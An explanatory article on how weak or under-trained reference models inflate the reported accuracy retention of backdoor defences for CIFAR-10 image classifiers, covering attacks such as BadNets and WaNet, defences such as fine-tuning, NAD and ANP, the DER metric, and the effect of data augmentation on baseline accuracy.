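# Weak baselines in backdoor defence research and how they inflate reported accuracy retention

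## How a backdoor defence is scored against an unprotected model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, usually by altering part of its training data. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor defence is a procedure meant to prevent or remove this behaviour. Researchers score a defence by how far it lowers the attack's success and how little accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs. They measure that loss against a reference model, which in most papers is the poisoned model with no defence. If the reference model was poor to begin with, the loss looks smaller than it is, and the defence may even seem to improve the model.

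### One attack and two measurements

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, especially those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point of test accuracy equals 100 pictures.

Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of the training pictures, pastes a small white square into the corner of each and changes all their labels to "aeroplane". The square is the trigger and aeroplane is the target class. The poisoning rate, the share of training data that the attacker altered, is 10%. A network trained on this data learns to recognise ordinary pictures of frogs and trucks, but it also learns to associate the white square with aeroplanes, so it outputs "aeroplane" for a picture of a frog with the square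 in the corner.

This is the BadNets attack, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described in *BadNets* (2017). In one demonstration, they backdoored a detector for American road signs, using a yellow Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified about 90% of stop signs with the note as speed-limit signs. On signs without the note, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector they trained without the backdoor. A customer who checked the backdoored detector on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to reject it.

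Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which it outputs the attacker's chosen answer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) already used the second measure, and gave a rate above 90% as an example of what an attacker wants. The attacker wants both numbers high, while the defender wants attack success close to zero and clean accuracy unchanged.

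A defence must be scored on both clean accuracy and attack success rate because ruining the model also stops the attack. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) reports an example. The unprotected BadNets model, listed under "No Defense", had a clean accuracy of 45.4% and an attack success rate of 99.98%. The Neural Cleanse defence cut attack success to 0.42%, but it also cut clean accuracy to 5.05%, too low for the model to be usable. Some papers combine the changes in both measures into a single score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER).

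Later attacks mostly changed the trigger. Chen and colleagues' attack, now usually called Blended, mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly, with a smooth distortion that people rarely notice. BPP, from Wang, Zhai and Ma's *BppAttack* (2022), uses a coarser set of colours as the trigger, with dithering to hide the change. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every picture, so that a trigger made for one picture does not work on another.

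These attacks differ in whether the attacker controls training, which matters for accuracy. BadNets and Blended need only poisoned data, and whoever trains on it can use any training procedure. In WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the attacker also controls the training, so each attack comes with its own training procedure. Anyone who includes one of these three attacks in a benchmark has to decide how much of that procedure to copy.

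### What the defences do

A defender can filter the data before training, change how the network learns from it during training, or repair the finished model afterwards. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 published defences and found that nearly 60% worked after training and 33% during it. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits.

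Defences that repair a finished model usually need some trusted, unpoisoned data, the clean-data budget. A common allowance is 5% of the training set, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Eight defences come up repeatedly in the evidence on weak references, and all but the last of them work after training:

- Fine-tuning (FT) trains the finished model for a while longer on the clean data, so that the link between trigger and target class fades.
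- Fine-pruning (FP), which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in *Fine-Pruning* (2018), deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what is left.
- Neural attention distillation (NAD), from Li, Lyu and colleagues' *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), fine-tunes one copy of the model as a "teacher", then trains the backdoored model to concentrate on the same parts of each picture as the teacher does.
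- Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), looks for neurons whose slight disturbance causes the most errors on clean pictures, and switches them off without any further fine-tuning.
- Neural Cleanse (NC) searches, class by class, for the smallest patch that would push pictures into that class, and repairs the model only if one patch is suspiciously small.
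- I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues' *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), searches for changes to clean pictures that fool the model and adjusts the model to resist them, taking account of how each step affects the other.
- Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) does something similar, but concentrates on altered pictures that fool both the backdoored model and the partly repaired one.
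- Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from Li, Koren and colleagues' *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), sets aside the training examples that the network learns suspiciously fast and later trains the network to unlearn them.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD all train the network further on clean images, using their own training procedures. This can raise accuracy as well as remove a backdoor. If the original training stopped early or left something out, the defence may make up for it. ANP's pruning adds no such training. An accuracy column that lists all these methods side by side therefore mixes defences that only prune the network with defences that also train it.

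### Training recipes and under-trained models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers and make the network easier to train. PreAct-ResNet18 is similar but applies normalisation and activation before each convolution (the operation that scans the picture for local patterns) instead of after it. WideResNet-16-1 is much smaller than the other two, with 16 layers and the narrowest setting of a design whose layers can be made wider.

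A training recipe includes the architecture, the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data), the optimiser that turns errors into parameter changes, the learning-rate schedule, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and data augmentation. Two people can train the same network on the same pictures and get accuracies several percentage points apart because the rest of their recipes differ.

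The learning rate sets the size of each change to the parameters. Each change comes from a small batch of pictures, so its direction is partly noise. Large steps are useful early on, when the network is far from a good solution, but near the end they keep knocking it back and forth around that solution. Annealing means lowering the learning rate so that the network can settle. A common version, cosine annealing, sets the rate at epoch *t* of *T* to

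starting rate × ½ × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)).

In a 100-epoch run, the learning rate falls to half its starting value by epoch 50 and to about a fortieth by epoch 90. A step schedule also lowers the rate, but in sudden drops. For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran started at 0.01, divided the rate by ten after every 100 epochs and trained until the network stopped improving. Their backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 reached 94.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

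*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested how much the learning-rate schedule affects accuracy by running WaNet's training code with nearly all the poison removed and changing only the schedule. Averaged over eleven runs per schedule, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 91.50% with the learning rate held at 0.01 for all 100 epochs and 94.18% with cosine annealing. The gap of 2.68 points is hard to attribute to chance, and it is about as large as the differences in accuracy loss between many defences.

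Data augmentation raises accuracy by reducing memorisation. A network with millions of parameters can come close to memorising 50,000 pictures, which helps little with pictures it has never seen. Augmentation changes the training pictures at random each time they are used, so the network has to rely on features that survive the changes, and these tend to carry over to the test set. Li, Lyu and colleagues, for example, used shifted crops, mirror images and small blanked-out squares when they fine-tuned models for NAD.

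Augmentation can also disturb a trigger, though. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* switched it off for its attacks because it weakens the backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, the main public benchmark in this field, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that their networks learned BadNets pictures more slowly than clean ones during training, and they suspect that the small patch does not survive augmentation well. An attack researcher therefore has an understandable reason to leave augmentation out, but doing so lowers the unprotected model's clean accuracy.

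A model is under-trained here if its accuracy is well below what the same architecture reaches with an ordinary training recipe. BackdoorBench reports 93.65% for a PreAct-ResNet18 trained normally on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues' network, at 91.50%, is under-trained by that standard.

A defended model has to be compared with an unprotected model of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, Li, Lyu and colleagues' unprotected BadNets model, a WideResNet-16-1, had a clean accuracy of 85.65%, while Wu and Wang's, a ResNet-18, had 93.73%. The smaller network surely explains some of the eight-point gap, and a weaker training recipe may explain some too, but the two figures alone are not enough to separate these causes.

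### Which model to compare with

Both of those papers measured accuracy against the model before the defence. NAD reduced the accuracy of its BadNets model from 85.65% to 81.17%, a loss of 4.48 points, using 5% of the training data. ANP reduced the accuracy of its own BadNets model from 93.73% to 90.20%, a loss of 3.53 points, using 1%. These losses measure only the change in accuracy, not how accurate each model was before or after the defence. Although the two losses are similar, ANP's defended model gets about 900 more test pictures right than NAD's.

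Using the unprotected, poisoned model as the reference makes sense in the situation that repair methods usually assume. Someone has downloaded a model from a stranger and has a few clean pictures, but has no other model and no access to the original training data. Comparing the repaired model with the downloaded one shows the owner how much accuracy they will lose or gain by running the defence. For that owner, a gain is real even if it comes from finishing somebody else's incomplete training. However, the comparison does not show how much of the change has to do with the backdoor.

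A defended model can also be compared with an undefended model trained on clean data, to measure how much accuracy it still lacks. The stated goal of *Anti-Backdoor Learning* was to train on possibly poisoned data and still get a model as good as one trained on purely clean data. This comparison suits defences that act during training, where the defender controls the training recipe and need not start from a finished model. It is informative only if both models were trained with the same recipe, because otherwise the difference in accuracy also includes the effect of changing the recipe.

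Even when the clean and unprotected models are trained with the same recipe, their clean accuracy can differ, because poisoning can lower it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Xu and colleagues' BadNets models started with clean accuracy 2.06 points below that of otherwise matching models without a working backdoor. A defence could recover one of those points and appear to improve the model, yet still leave it about a point less accurate than if it had been trained on clean data.

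Neither reference shows how the defence affects a clean model. To measure this, Xu and colleagues use a never-poisoned twin, which has the same recipe and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) as the poisoned model but no effective backdoor. They run the identical defence on the twin and record how much clean accuracy it loses. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. The tare is also the accuracy an owner loses by running the defence as a precaution on a model that turns out to be clean.

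Most of the "never-poisoned" twins had ten poisoned pictures among their 50,000, because BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Xu and colleagues kept a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%, and the CIFAR-10 twins that passed scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. A rate of exactly zero should not be expected, since any classifier sometimes mistakes a picture for one of the target class.

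Neural Cleanse fits this scheme less well than the other defences because it repairs a model only when its detector finds a suspicious patch. On many clean twins it therefore does nothing, and the loss is zero. That is the right figure for an owner who wants to know how much accuracy a clean model will lose if they run Neural Cleanse on it, but it doesn't measure the effect of the repair itself after a false alarm.

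Building a twin also requires knowing which training examples were poisoned. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know this, unlike researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest instead training a separate clean model with the same architecture and training recipe, then applying the same defence to it. This still requires knowing the recipe, which may not come with a downloaded model.

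## How a weak reference model changes the reported accuracy cost

The accuracy cost of a defence is a subtraction. If *R* is the reference model's clean accuracy and *D* is the defended model's, then

accuracy cost = *R* − *D*,

in percentage points. If the defended model is the more accurate of the two, the cost is negative and papers report it as a gain. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the retention ratio, *D*/*R*, which is the share of the reference model's accuracy that the defended model keeps.

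Suppose a defence always leaves a model with 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, whatever its accuracy before. With a 90% reference, the accuracy cost is −3 points and the retention ratio is 103.3%, so the defence seems to improve the model. With a 95% reference, the cost is 2 points and the ratio is 97.9%. The defended model is equally accurate in both cases, so the five-point difference in cost comes entirely from the reference.

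### Why retraining and pruning behave differently

In this example, a reference model that is one point less accurate makes the reported accuracy cost one point lower, because the defended model's accuracy does not depend on its starting accuracy. This may not hold for a defence that only removes weights. If pruning always lowers accuracy by 2 points, it takes a 90% model to 88% and a 95% model to 93%, so the reported cost is 2 points in both cases.

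Real defences can fall anywhere between returning every model to the same accuracy and taking the same amount off every model. As a rough approximation, let the defended accuracy be *D* = *a* + *sR*, where *R* is the reference model's accuracy, *a* is a constant and *s* lies between 0 and 1. The first extreme is *s* = 0 and the second is *s* = 1. The reported cost, *R* − *D*, is then (1 − *s*)*R* − *a*, so a reference that is one point weaker lowers the reported cost by 1 − *s* points.

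In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested pruning with and without fine-tuning afterwards. One of their two weakest backdoored models started at 84.55% clean accuracy and their strongest at 94.03%. Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts, 9.13 points on the weak model and 9.37 on the strong one. Pruning followed by fine-tuning left the weak model at 90.67%, 6.12 points above its starting accuracy, and the strong one at 94.05%, practically unchanged.

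Fine-tuning has this effect because it changes a model's parameters in response to the errors the model makes on clean data. The parameters of a model that already classifies nearly all of that data correctly therefore change little. Wu and colleagues saw this with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters pictures of the target class but leaves their labels unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly before the defence. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activity of its neurons much more. After enough further training, a weak model's final accuracy depends mostly on the defence's own learning rate, number of epochs and clean data.

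Not every defence brings models to a similar accuracy regardless of where they start, so researchers have to measure whether a given defence does. Xu and colleagues ran several defences on never-poisoned twins from four training set-ups, whose accuracies spanned 3.07 points. After fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD or SAU, the twins were less than a point apart, but after I-BAU they still spanned 3.26 points. On another architecture, VGG19-BN, twins that started at different accuracies were still 1.72 points apart after being defended. Xu and colleagues also cut short the training of a clean model in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox. Fine-tuning raised that model's accuracy by 6.10 points and NAD raised it by 7.23, whereas pruning lowered it.

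### Three faults behind the same reported gain

Xu and colleagues use the never-poisoned twin to split the reported cost into three parts. Let *U* be the clean accuracy of the unprotected model, *T* that of its twin, and *T′* that of the twin after the same defence. Then

*R* − *D* = [(*U* − *D*) − (*T* − *T′*)] + (*T* − *T′*) + (*R* − *U*).

The equation holds for any numbers, since *U*, *T* and *T′* cancel on the right. The part in square brackets is the interaction with poisoning, which is how much more accuracy the poisoned model loses to the defence than the twin. *T* − *T′* is the tare. *R* − *U* is the drift of the reporting baseline, which is zero if the reference is the same unprotected model that went into the defence. For example, when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their BadNets models, the reported cost was 1.01 points, made up of 0.88 points of interaction, 0.13 of tare and no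 drift.

A reference model can be weak because it was under-trained, because the defended model had a better training recipe, or because the poison damaged the reference. Each fault affects a different part of the equation. The invented figures below again assume that the defence leaves every model, including the twin, at 93% accuracy.

| Reference model | *R* | *U* | *T* | Interaction | Tare | Drift | Reported cost |
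|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95 | 95 | 95 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Under-trained by its recipe | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Weaker recipe than the defended model's | 90 | 95 | 95 | 0 | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| Damaged by the poison | 90 | 90 | 95 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −3 |

All three weak references give the same reported gain of 3 points, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell which fault produced it.

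A training recipe that under-trains the reference also under-trains the twin, and the defence improves both. A better recipe could have produced the same improvement without any defence.

If the defended model and the reference were trained with different recipes, higher accuracy in the defended model doesn't show that the defence improved it. The defended model may have been trained for more epochs or with more data augmentation, and gained more accuracy from this than the 2 points it lost to the defence. Here *U* must be the accuracy of an unprotected model trained with the defended model's recipe. Unless someone trains that model, we can't know how much the weak reference distorts the reported accuracy cost.

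A reference model damaged by the poison is a different case, because the defence repairs harm that the attack caused. Zhu and colleagues' weakest models came from two clean-label attacks and had clean accuracies of 84.55% and 84.49%. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, a tenth of the training set, so a 10% poisoning rate uses up the entire target class, which here is aeroplanes. The network trains on no unaltered aeroplanes, which probably explains why these models were about nine points less accurate than a normal one. The clean data given to the defence includes the unaltered aeroplanes that were missing from training.

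Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, is a form of fine-tuning. At each step it searches for the small parameter change that raises the error most, then adjusts the model to perform well despite that change. It raised the two damaged models' accuracy to 90.72% and 91.16%. Average accuracy over all ten attacks rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, an apparent gain of 0.86 points. Over the eight attacks that were not clean-label, it fell by 0.53 points on average. ANP, which only prunes, left the damaged models at 82.55% and 83.87%.

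A difference in starting accuracy can produce an interaction without any backdoor, so the interaction does not necessarily measure the accuracy lost by removing one. Xu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of never-poisoned models by giving 3% of the training pictures wrong labels or by training on only 75% of the data, which left the models 1.21 and 1.12 points below their twins, respectively. They then ran the same fine-tuning and pruning defences on all of them. The models trained with wrong labels lost 0.65 points less than their twins, while those trained on less data lost 0.25 points more, a difference small enough to be chance. Further training on clean pictures apparently repairs the harm from wrong labels but not the harm from missing data. The size of a starting gap is therefore not enough to work out how much of the interaction comes from removing the backdoor.

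### The gain-score problem in psychology

Psychologists and education researchers have long had a similar problem with measuring change. *How We Should Measure "Change"* (Cronbach and Furby, 1970) argued that raw gain scores, such as a pupil's test score after a course minus the score before it, lead to false conclusions because they are tied to the random error in each test. A pupil who has a bad day at the first test will seem to have learned more than an equally able pupil who did not. Cronbach and Furby thought gain scores rarely useful, however carefully adjusted.

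Random test error is small for image classifiers. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, so a weak reference model's low accuracy is mostly real. A lower reference accuracy still increases the gain if accuracy after the defence stays the same, whether the cause is noise or real weakness. If a defence returns every model to 93%, the gain is 93 − *R* percentage points and depends only on the reference accuracy, *R*.

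More than 25 years after Cronbach and Furby, Zimmerman defended simple gain scores. He argued that their reputation for unreliability rested on misleading assumptions about test data, and that they could be more useful in research than most people believed. His argument does not justify comparison with a weak reference model, because a gain can be the same every time it is measured and still mainly reflect the model's starting point.

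The psychometrician Frederic Lord described a related puzzle in 1967. In his invented example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effect of its dining-hall food. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's has changed. One statistician compares the gains and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men gained more. Lord concluded that no statistical procedure can reliably correct for uncontrolled preexisting differences. Unlike Lord's statisticians, backdoor researchers can retrain their models to give them equal starting points.

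### The defence effectiveness rating

Zhu and colleagues also introduced the defence effectiveness rating in their FT-SAM paper, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for BackdoorBench. The formula is

DER = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1],

with both falls measured from the unprotected model and written as fractions, so that 2 points is 0.02. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The "max(0, …)" around each fall is a clip that replaces any negative number with zero.

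Suppose the defence that always leaves a model at 93% accuracy cuts attack success from 100% to 2%. With the 95% reference, accuracy falls by 2 points, so the clip has no effect and DER is ½ × (0.98 − 0.02 + 1) = 0.980. With the 90% reference, accuracy rises by 3 points, but the clip sets this change to zero and DER is ½ × (0.98 − 0 + 1) = 0.990. Without the clip, DER would be ½ × (0.98 + 0.03 + 1) = 1.005, which is above its maximum of 1.

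The clip therefore reduces the advantage of a weak reference in this example from 0.025 to 0.010. But it also hides any accuracy gain over the reference. Against the 90% reference, a defence that leaves the model at 90% accuracy gets the same accuracy term as one that leaves it at 93%.

Zhu and colleagues said they added the clip because accuracy and attack success rarely increase under a defence. But in their main CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy was higher than the unprotected model's in 24 of the 90 combinations of attack and defence. Half of those 24 involved the two clean-label attacks that had damaged the reference. The clip removes such gains from DER, but the accuracy column next to it still includes them. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), for instance, uses the same clipped score and presents an average accuracy of 91.70%,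 against 91.34% with no defence, as a sign of little accuracy loss.

### What cancels in a ranking

A weak reference does much less harm to a comparison between defences on the same attack. If two defences leave the model with accuracies *D*₁ and *D*₂, the difference between their costs is

(*R* − *D*₁) − (*R* − *D*₂) = *D*₂ − *D*₁,

and *R* has gone. Ranking by retention ratio gives the same order, because both accuracies are divided by the same number. Averages over several attacks cancel too, provided every defence faced the same models. The reference matters again as soon as somebody reads one cost by itself, compares costs on different attacks, or sets a figure from one paper beside a figure from another.

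The clip in DER can break this cancellation. Suppose one defence leaves 93% accuracy and 2% attack success, and another leaves 90.5% and 1%. If attack success starts at 100%, their scores against a 95% reference are 0.980 and 0.9725, so the more accurate model scores higher. Against a 90% reference, the scores are 0.990 and 0.995, and the order reverses because both models exceed the reference accuracy and DER counts no accuracy loss for either. This may be rare in practice. Xu and colleagues recalculated DER over nine attacks, using the same well-trained BadNets twin as the reference for all of them, and none of the 28 pairs of defences changed order.

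Also, only the number *R* cancels, and each defence still has to work on the weak model. A defence that retrains, such as FT-SAM, can make up for a poor start, whereas a pruning defence such as ANP cannot. Against the Blended attack, where Zhu and colleagues' model started at 93.44%, ANP finished with slightly higher accuracy than FT-SAM, 93.00% to 92.44%. On the clean-label model, which started at 84.55%, ANP finished eight points behind FT-SAM. The attacks differ in other ways, but a low start favours the defence that retrains.

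Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining the WaNet models with a learning rate that decayed properly. Three of the 28 pairs of defences changed order when ranked by DER, but none of the three differences was clearly larger than the variation between seeds. So a better starting model can alter a ranking, but there is little sign that it did so reliably here.

### Accuracy cutoffs and the security result

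Researchers often choose how strongly to apply a defence based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose. The reference model then affects the measured attack success as well as the measured accuracy loss.

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) stopped any defence that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2%. Their backdoors could make a model assign a picture to any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs. Fine-pruning at the strength used in earlier work exceeded the limit, so they cut the share of pruned filters to 0.1%. With 5,000 poisoned pictures in the training set, attack success was still 95.2% after pruning, only 0.3 points lower than before. They also found that the more accuracy they allowed a defence to lose, the more it weakened the backdoor, in a roughly linear trade-off. Neural Cleanse was an exception because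 it hardly lowered accuracy.

Their backdoored models were as accurate as one trained on clean data, so they were not a weak reference. To see the effect of a weak one, suppose a retraining defence has adjustable strength. At its weakest setting, it leaves 93% accuracy and 80% attack success, and each step up lowers accuracy by one point and attack success by 15. Suppose also that accuracy may fall at most two points below the reference. With a 95% reference, accuracy can fall only to 93%, so the defence must stay at its weakest setting and looks ineffective. With a 90% reference, accuracy can fall to 88%, which allows five steps up and reduces attack success to 5%. The same defence now appears effective, with a reported accuracy loss of only two points.

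If a pruning method lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points, a limit on accuracy loss stops pruning at the same strength whatever the reference model. The security result still depends heavily on the limit. In Xu and colleagues' own BadNets tests, ANP with a two-point limit lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, but it left an average attack success of 51% and removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. Pruning a fixed 20% of the network instead removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 models, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and ruined 2 other models.

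Choosing the setting with the highest DER avoids a fixed limit. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses this rule for a method that detects suspicious inputs. If a method only flags inputs and never retrains the model, accuracy cannot rise above the reference, so the clip never applies and *R* does not affect which setting is chosen. For a defence that retrains the model, the reference can change the choice. Suppose a stronger setting lowers attack success by half a point and accuracy from 93% to 92%. With a 95% reference, this lowers DER, so the rule rejects the stronger setting. With a 90% reference, the rule picks it, because both accuracies are above the reference and DER ignores the loss.

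## Data augmentation and the accuracy of the unprotected model

Training without data augmentation can easily produce a weak reference model. On CIFAR-10, omitting it can lower a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by almost eight points, about twice as much as BadNets models lose under NAD and ANP in the papers that introduced those defences.

### Accuracy with and without augmentation

To test whether published poisoning attacks still worked against ordinary training, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with and without random crops and mirror images, and averaged the results of ten models for each recipe. All the models in this table also used normalisation, which rescales the colour values before training and changed test accuracy by half a point at most.

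| Network | Training accuracy, without → with | Test accuracy, without → with | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100.00% → 99.99% | 87.10% → 94.96% | 7.86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.99% → 99.88% | 82.04% → 93.36% | 11.32 |
| First AlexNet variant | 99.99% → 90.35% | 74.45% → 82.36% | 7.91 |
| Second AlexNet variant | 100.00% → 98.80% | 77.35% → 84.30% | 6.95 |

Within each row, the rest of the recipe stayed the same. Both ResNet-18 runs, for example, lasted 200 epochs and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Augmentation reduced that network's error rate from 12.9% to 5.0%. It also changed the gaps between networks. MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, was five points behind ResNet-18 without augmentation and 1.6 points behind with it.

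The first AlexNet variant, an older and simpler design, used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) raised its accuracy with augmentation from 82.36% to 85.91%. An unprotected model trained with Adam and without augmentation could therefore be more than 11 percentage points below what the same architecture can reach, mostly because it lacks augmentation.

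DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, made a similar comparison earlier, averaging five runs per recipe. Their ResNet-18 reached 89.37% accuracy without augmentation and 95.28% with crops and mirror images, a gain of 5.91 points. A much wider network, WideResNet-28-10, gained 3.10 points, from 93.03% to 96.13%.

Without augmentation, DeVries and Taylor's ResNet-18 was about two points more accurate than Schwarzschild and colleagues'. DeVries and Taylor used stronger weight decay, which may explain some of the difference, since weight decay also discourages memorisation. The accuracy lost by omitting augmentation therefore depends on the network and the rest of the training recipe, but it was at least three points in all six comparisons.

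### How the augmentations work

The usual random crop adds four blank pixels to every side of a CIFAR-10 picture, then cuts a 32-by-32 square from a random position in the resulting 40-by-40 picture. There are nine possible positions horizontally and nine vertically, so each picture has 81 possible crops. Flipping the crop left to right half the time doubles this to 162 versions. In a 200-epoch run, the network trains on each version about 1.2 times on average, always with the original label.

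Cutout blanks out part of each picture, which in DeVries and Taylor's work was a 16-by-16 square, a quarter of the picture's area, centred on a random pixel. If the network usually recognises a frog by its head, it has to use the legs or the body when the square covers the head. DeVries and Taylor found it critical for good results to let the square extend past the picture's edge, so that some pictures stay mostly visible. Adding cutout to crops and flips raised their ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.28% to 96.01%, while cutout without crops and flips reached only 90.69%.

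Mixup blends two whole pictures and their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined the new picture and label as

*x̃* = *λxᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*xⱼ* and *ỹ* = *λyᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*yⱼ*,

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are two training pictures, *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* are their labels, and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.7, a frog and a truck become a double exposure that is 70% frog, and the correct answer becomes 70% frog and 30% truck. This trains the network to change its answer gradually between one example and another, instead of jumping abruptly somewhere in between. On a PreAct-ResNet18, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.4% to 95.8%.

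CutMix combines the two ideas by filling the missing square with part of another picture. The label is split in proportion to area, so a frog picture with a quarter of its area replaced by truck is labelled 75% frog and 25% truck. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argued in *CutMix* that cutout wastes the blanked-out pixels and that mixup makes unnatural pictures. They compared all three methods on PyramidNet-200, a large network that reached 96.15% without them. Cutout raised this to 96.90%, mixup to 96.91% and CutMix to 97.12%. All four figures are the best test accuracy at any point during training, so they are probably slightly too high.

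None of these three methods added more than about 1.5 points to a network already above 94%. Crops and flips added between three and eleven points to the networks discussed above. Omitting CutMix but keeping crops and flips weakens the baseline slightly, while omitting all augmentation may weaken it a lot.

### Why augmentation raises test accuracy

One explanation is that augmentation works like extra data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how many real pictures it could replace. They trained ResNet-18 models on different amounts of CINIC-10, a larger dataset built to resemble CIFAR-10, and fitted one curve to the accuracy of models with augmentation and another to that of models without it. If *f*₁(*x*) is the accuracy with augmentation on *x* pictures and *f*₀ is the curve without it, the number of extra pictures that augmentation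 is worth is

*f*₀⁻¹(*f*₁(*x*)) − *x*.

The first term is the number of pictures that a network without augmentation would need for the same accuracy. At 50,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, a strong mixture of random changes called TrivialAug raised accuracy as much as adding about 100,000 pictures. A network trained without augmentation would therefore need about three times as many pictures to match it.

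Augmentation also teaches the network which changes do not matter, such as the direction a frog is facing, but this probably explains only part of its benefit. Geiping and colleagues also tested networks built to always give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. On small and medium-sized training sets, augmentation could help more than this built-in symmetry. They found that augmentation also adds randomness to each training step, which tends to lead to solutions where small changes in the parameters do little harm. Other researchers have linked such solutions to better accuracy on new data.

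Longer training does not replace augmentation. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained a small network 400 times per setting. Every run used small random shifts, and some settings also used mirror images. The network averaged 93.06% accuracy after 80 epochs without mirror images and 93.10% after 10 epochs with them. Cutout lowered accuracy by about a point in the 10-epoch runs but raised it by 0.3 points in the 80-epoch runs.

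### Why training accuracy hides the problem

People usually judge whether a network has finished learning by its training accuracy. Schwarzschild and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached a training accuracy of 100.00% without augmentation and 99.99% with it. The two recipes are equally good by this measure, but their test accuracies differ by almost eight points.

Without augmentation, the network can reach that score partly by memorising the training images, which leaves it few errors to learn from. The training curve then flattens before the network has learned all it could about classes such as frogs and trucks.

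Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can reach perfect training accuracy and still do no better than chance on test data. They trained a small version of the Inception network on CIFAR-10 with every training label replaced by a random one. It reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.78% test accuracy, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% training accuracy both with and without random crops, but its test accuracy was 89.05% with crops and 86.03% without.

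This was surprising because, according to the classical theory that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes, a sufficiently simple model that does badly on new data should also make errors on its training data. Large networks can do badly on new data without making those errors. Training accuracy can even be higher for the worse recipe. The first AlexNet variant had 99.99% training accuracy without augmentation and 90.35% with it, yet it was eight points more accurate on test pictures when trained with augmentation.

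In a backdoor experiment, an author who sees a flat training curve and 100% training accuracy may take an attack success rate near 100% as further evidence that the unprotected model is ready to use as a baseline. The author would recognise a test accuracy of 87% as low only if they knew that the same network can reach 95%.

### What a small network can reach

Good CIFAR-10 models were already cheap to train before most of the defence papers discussed here were published. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, reported a CIFAR-10 training run that cost 26 US cents. When the group entered a competition for training speed, the leading entry took a little over an hour to reach 94% accuracy.

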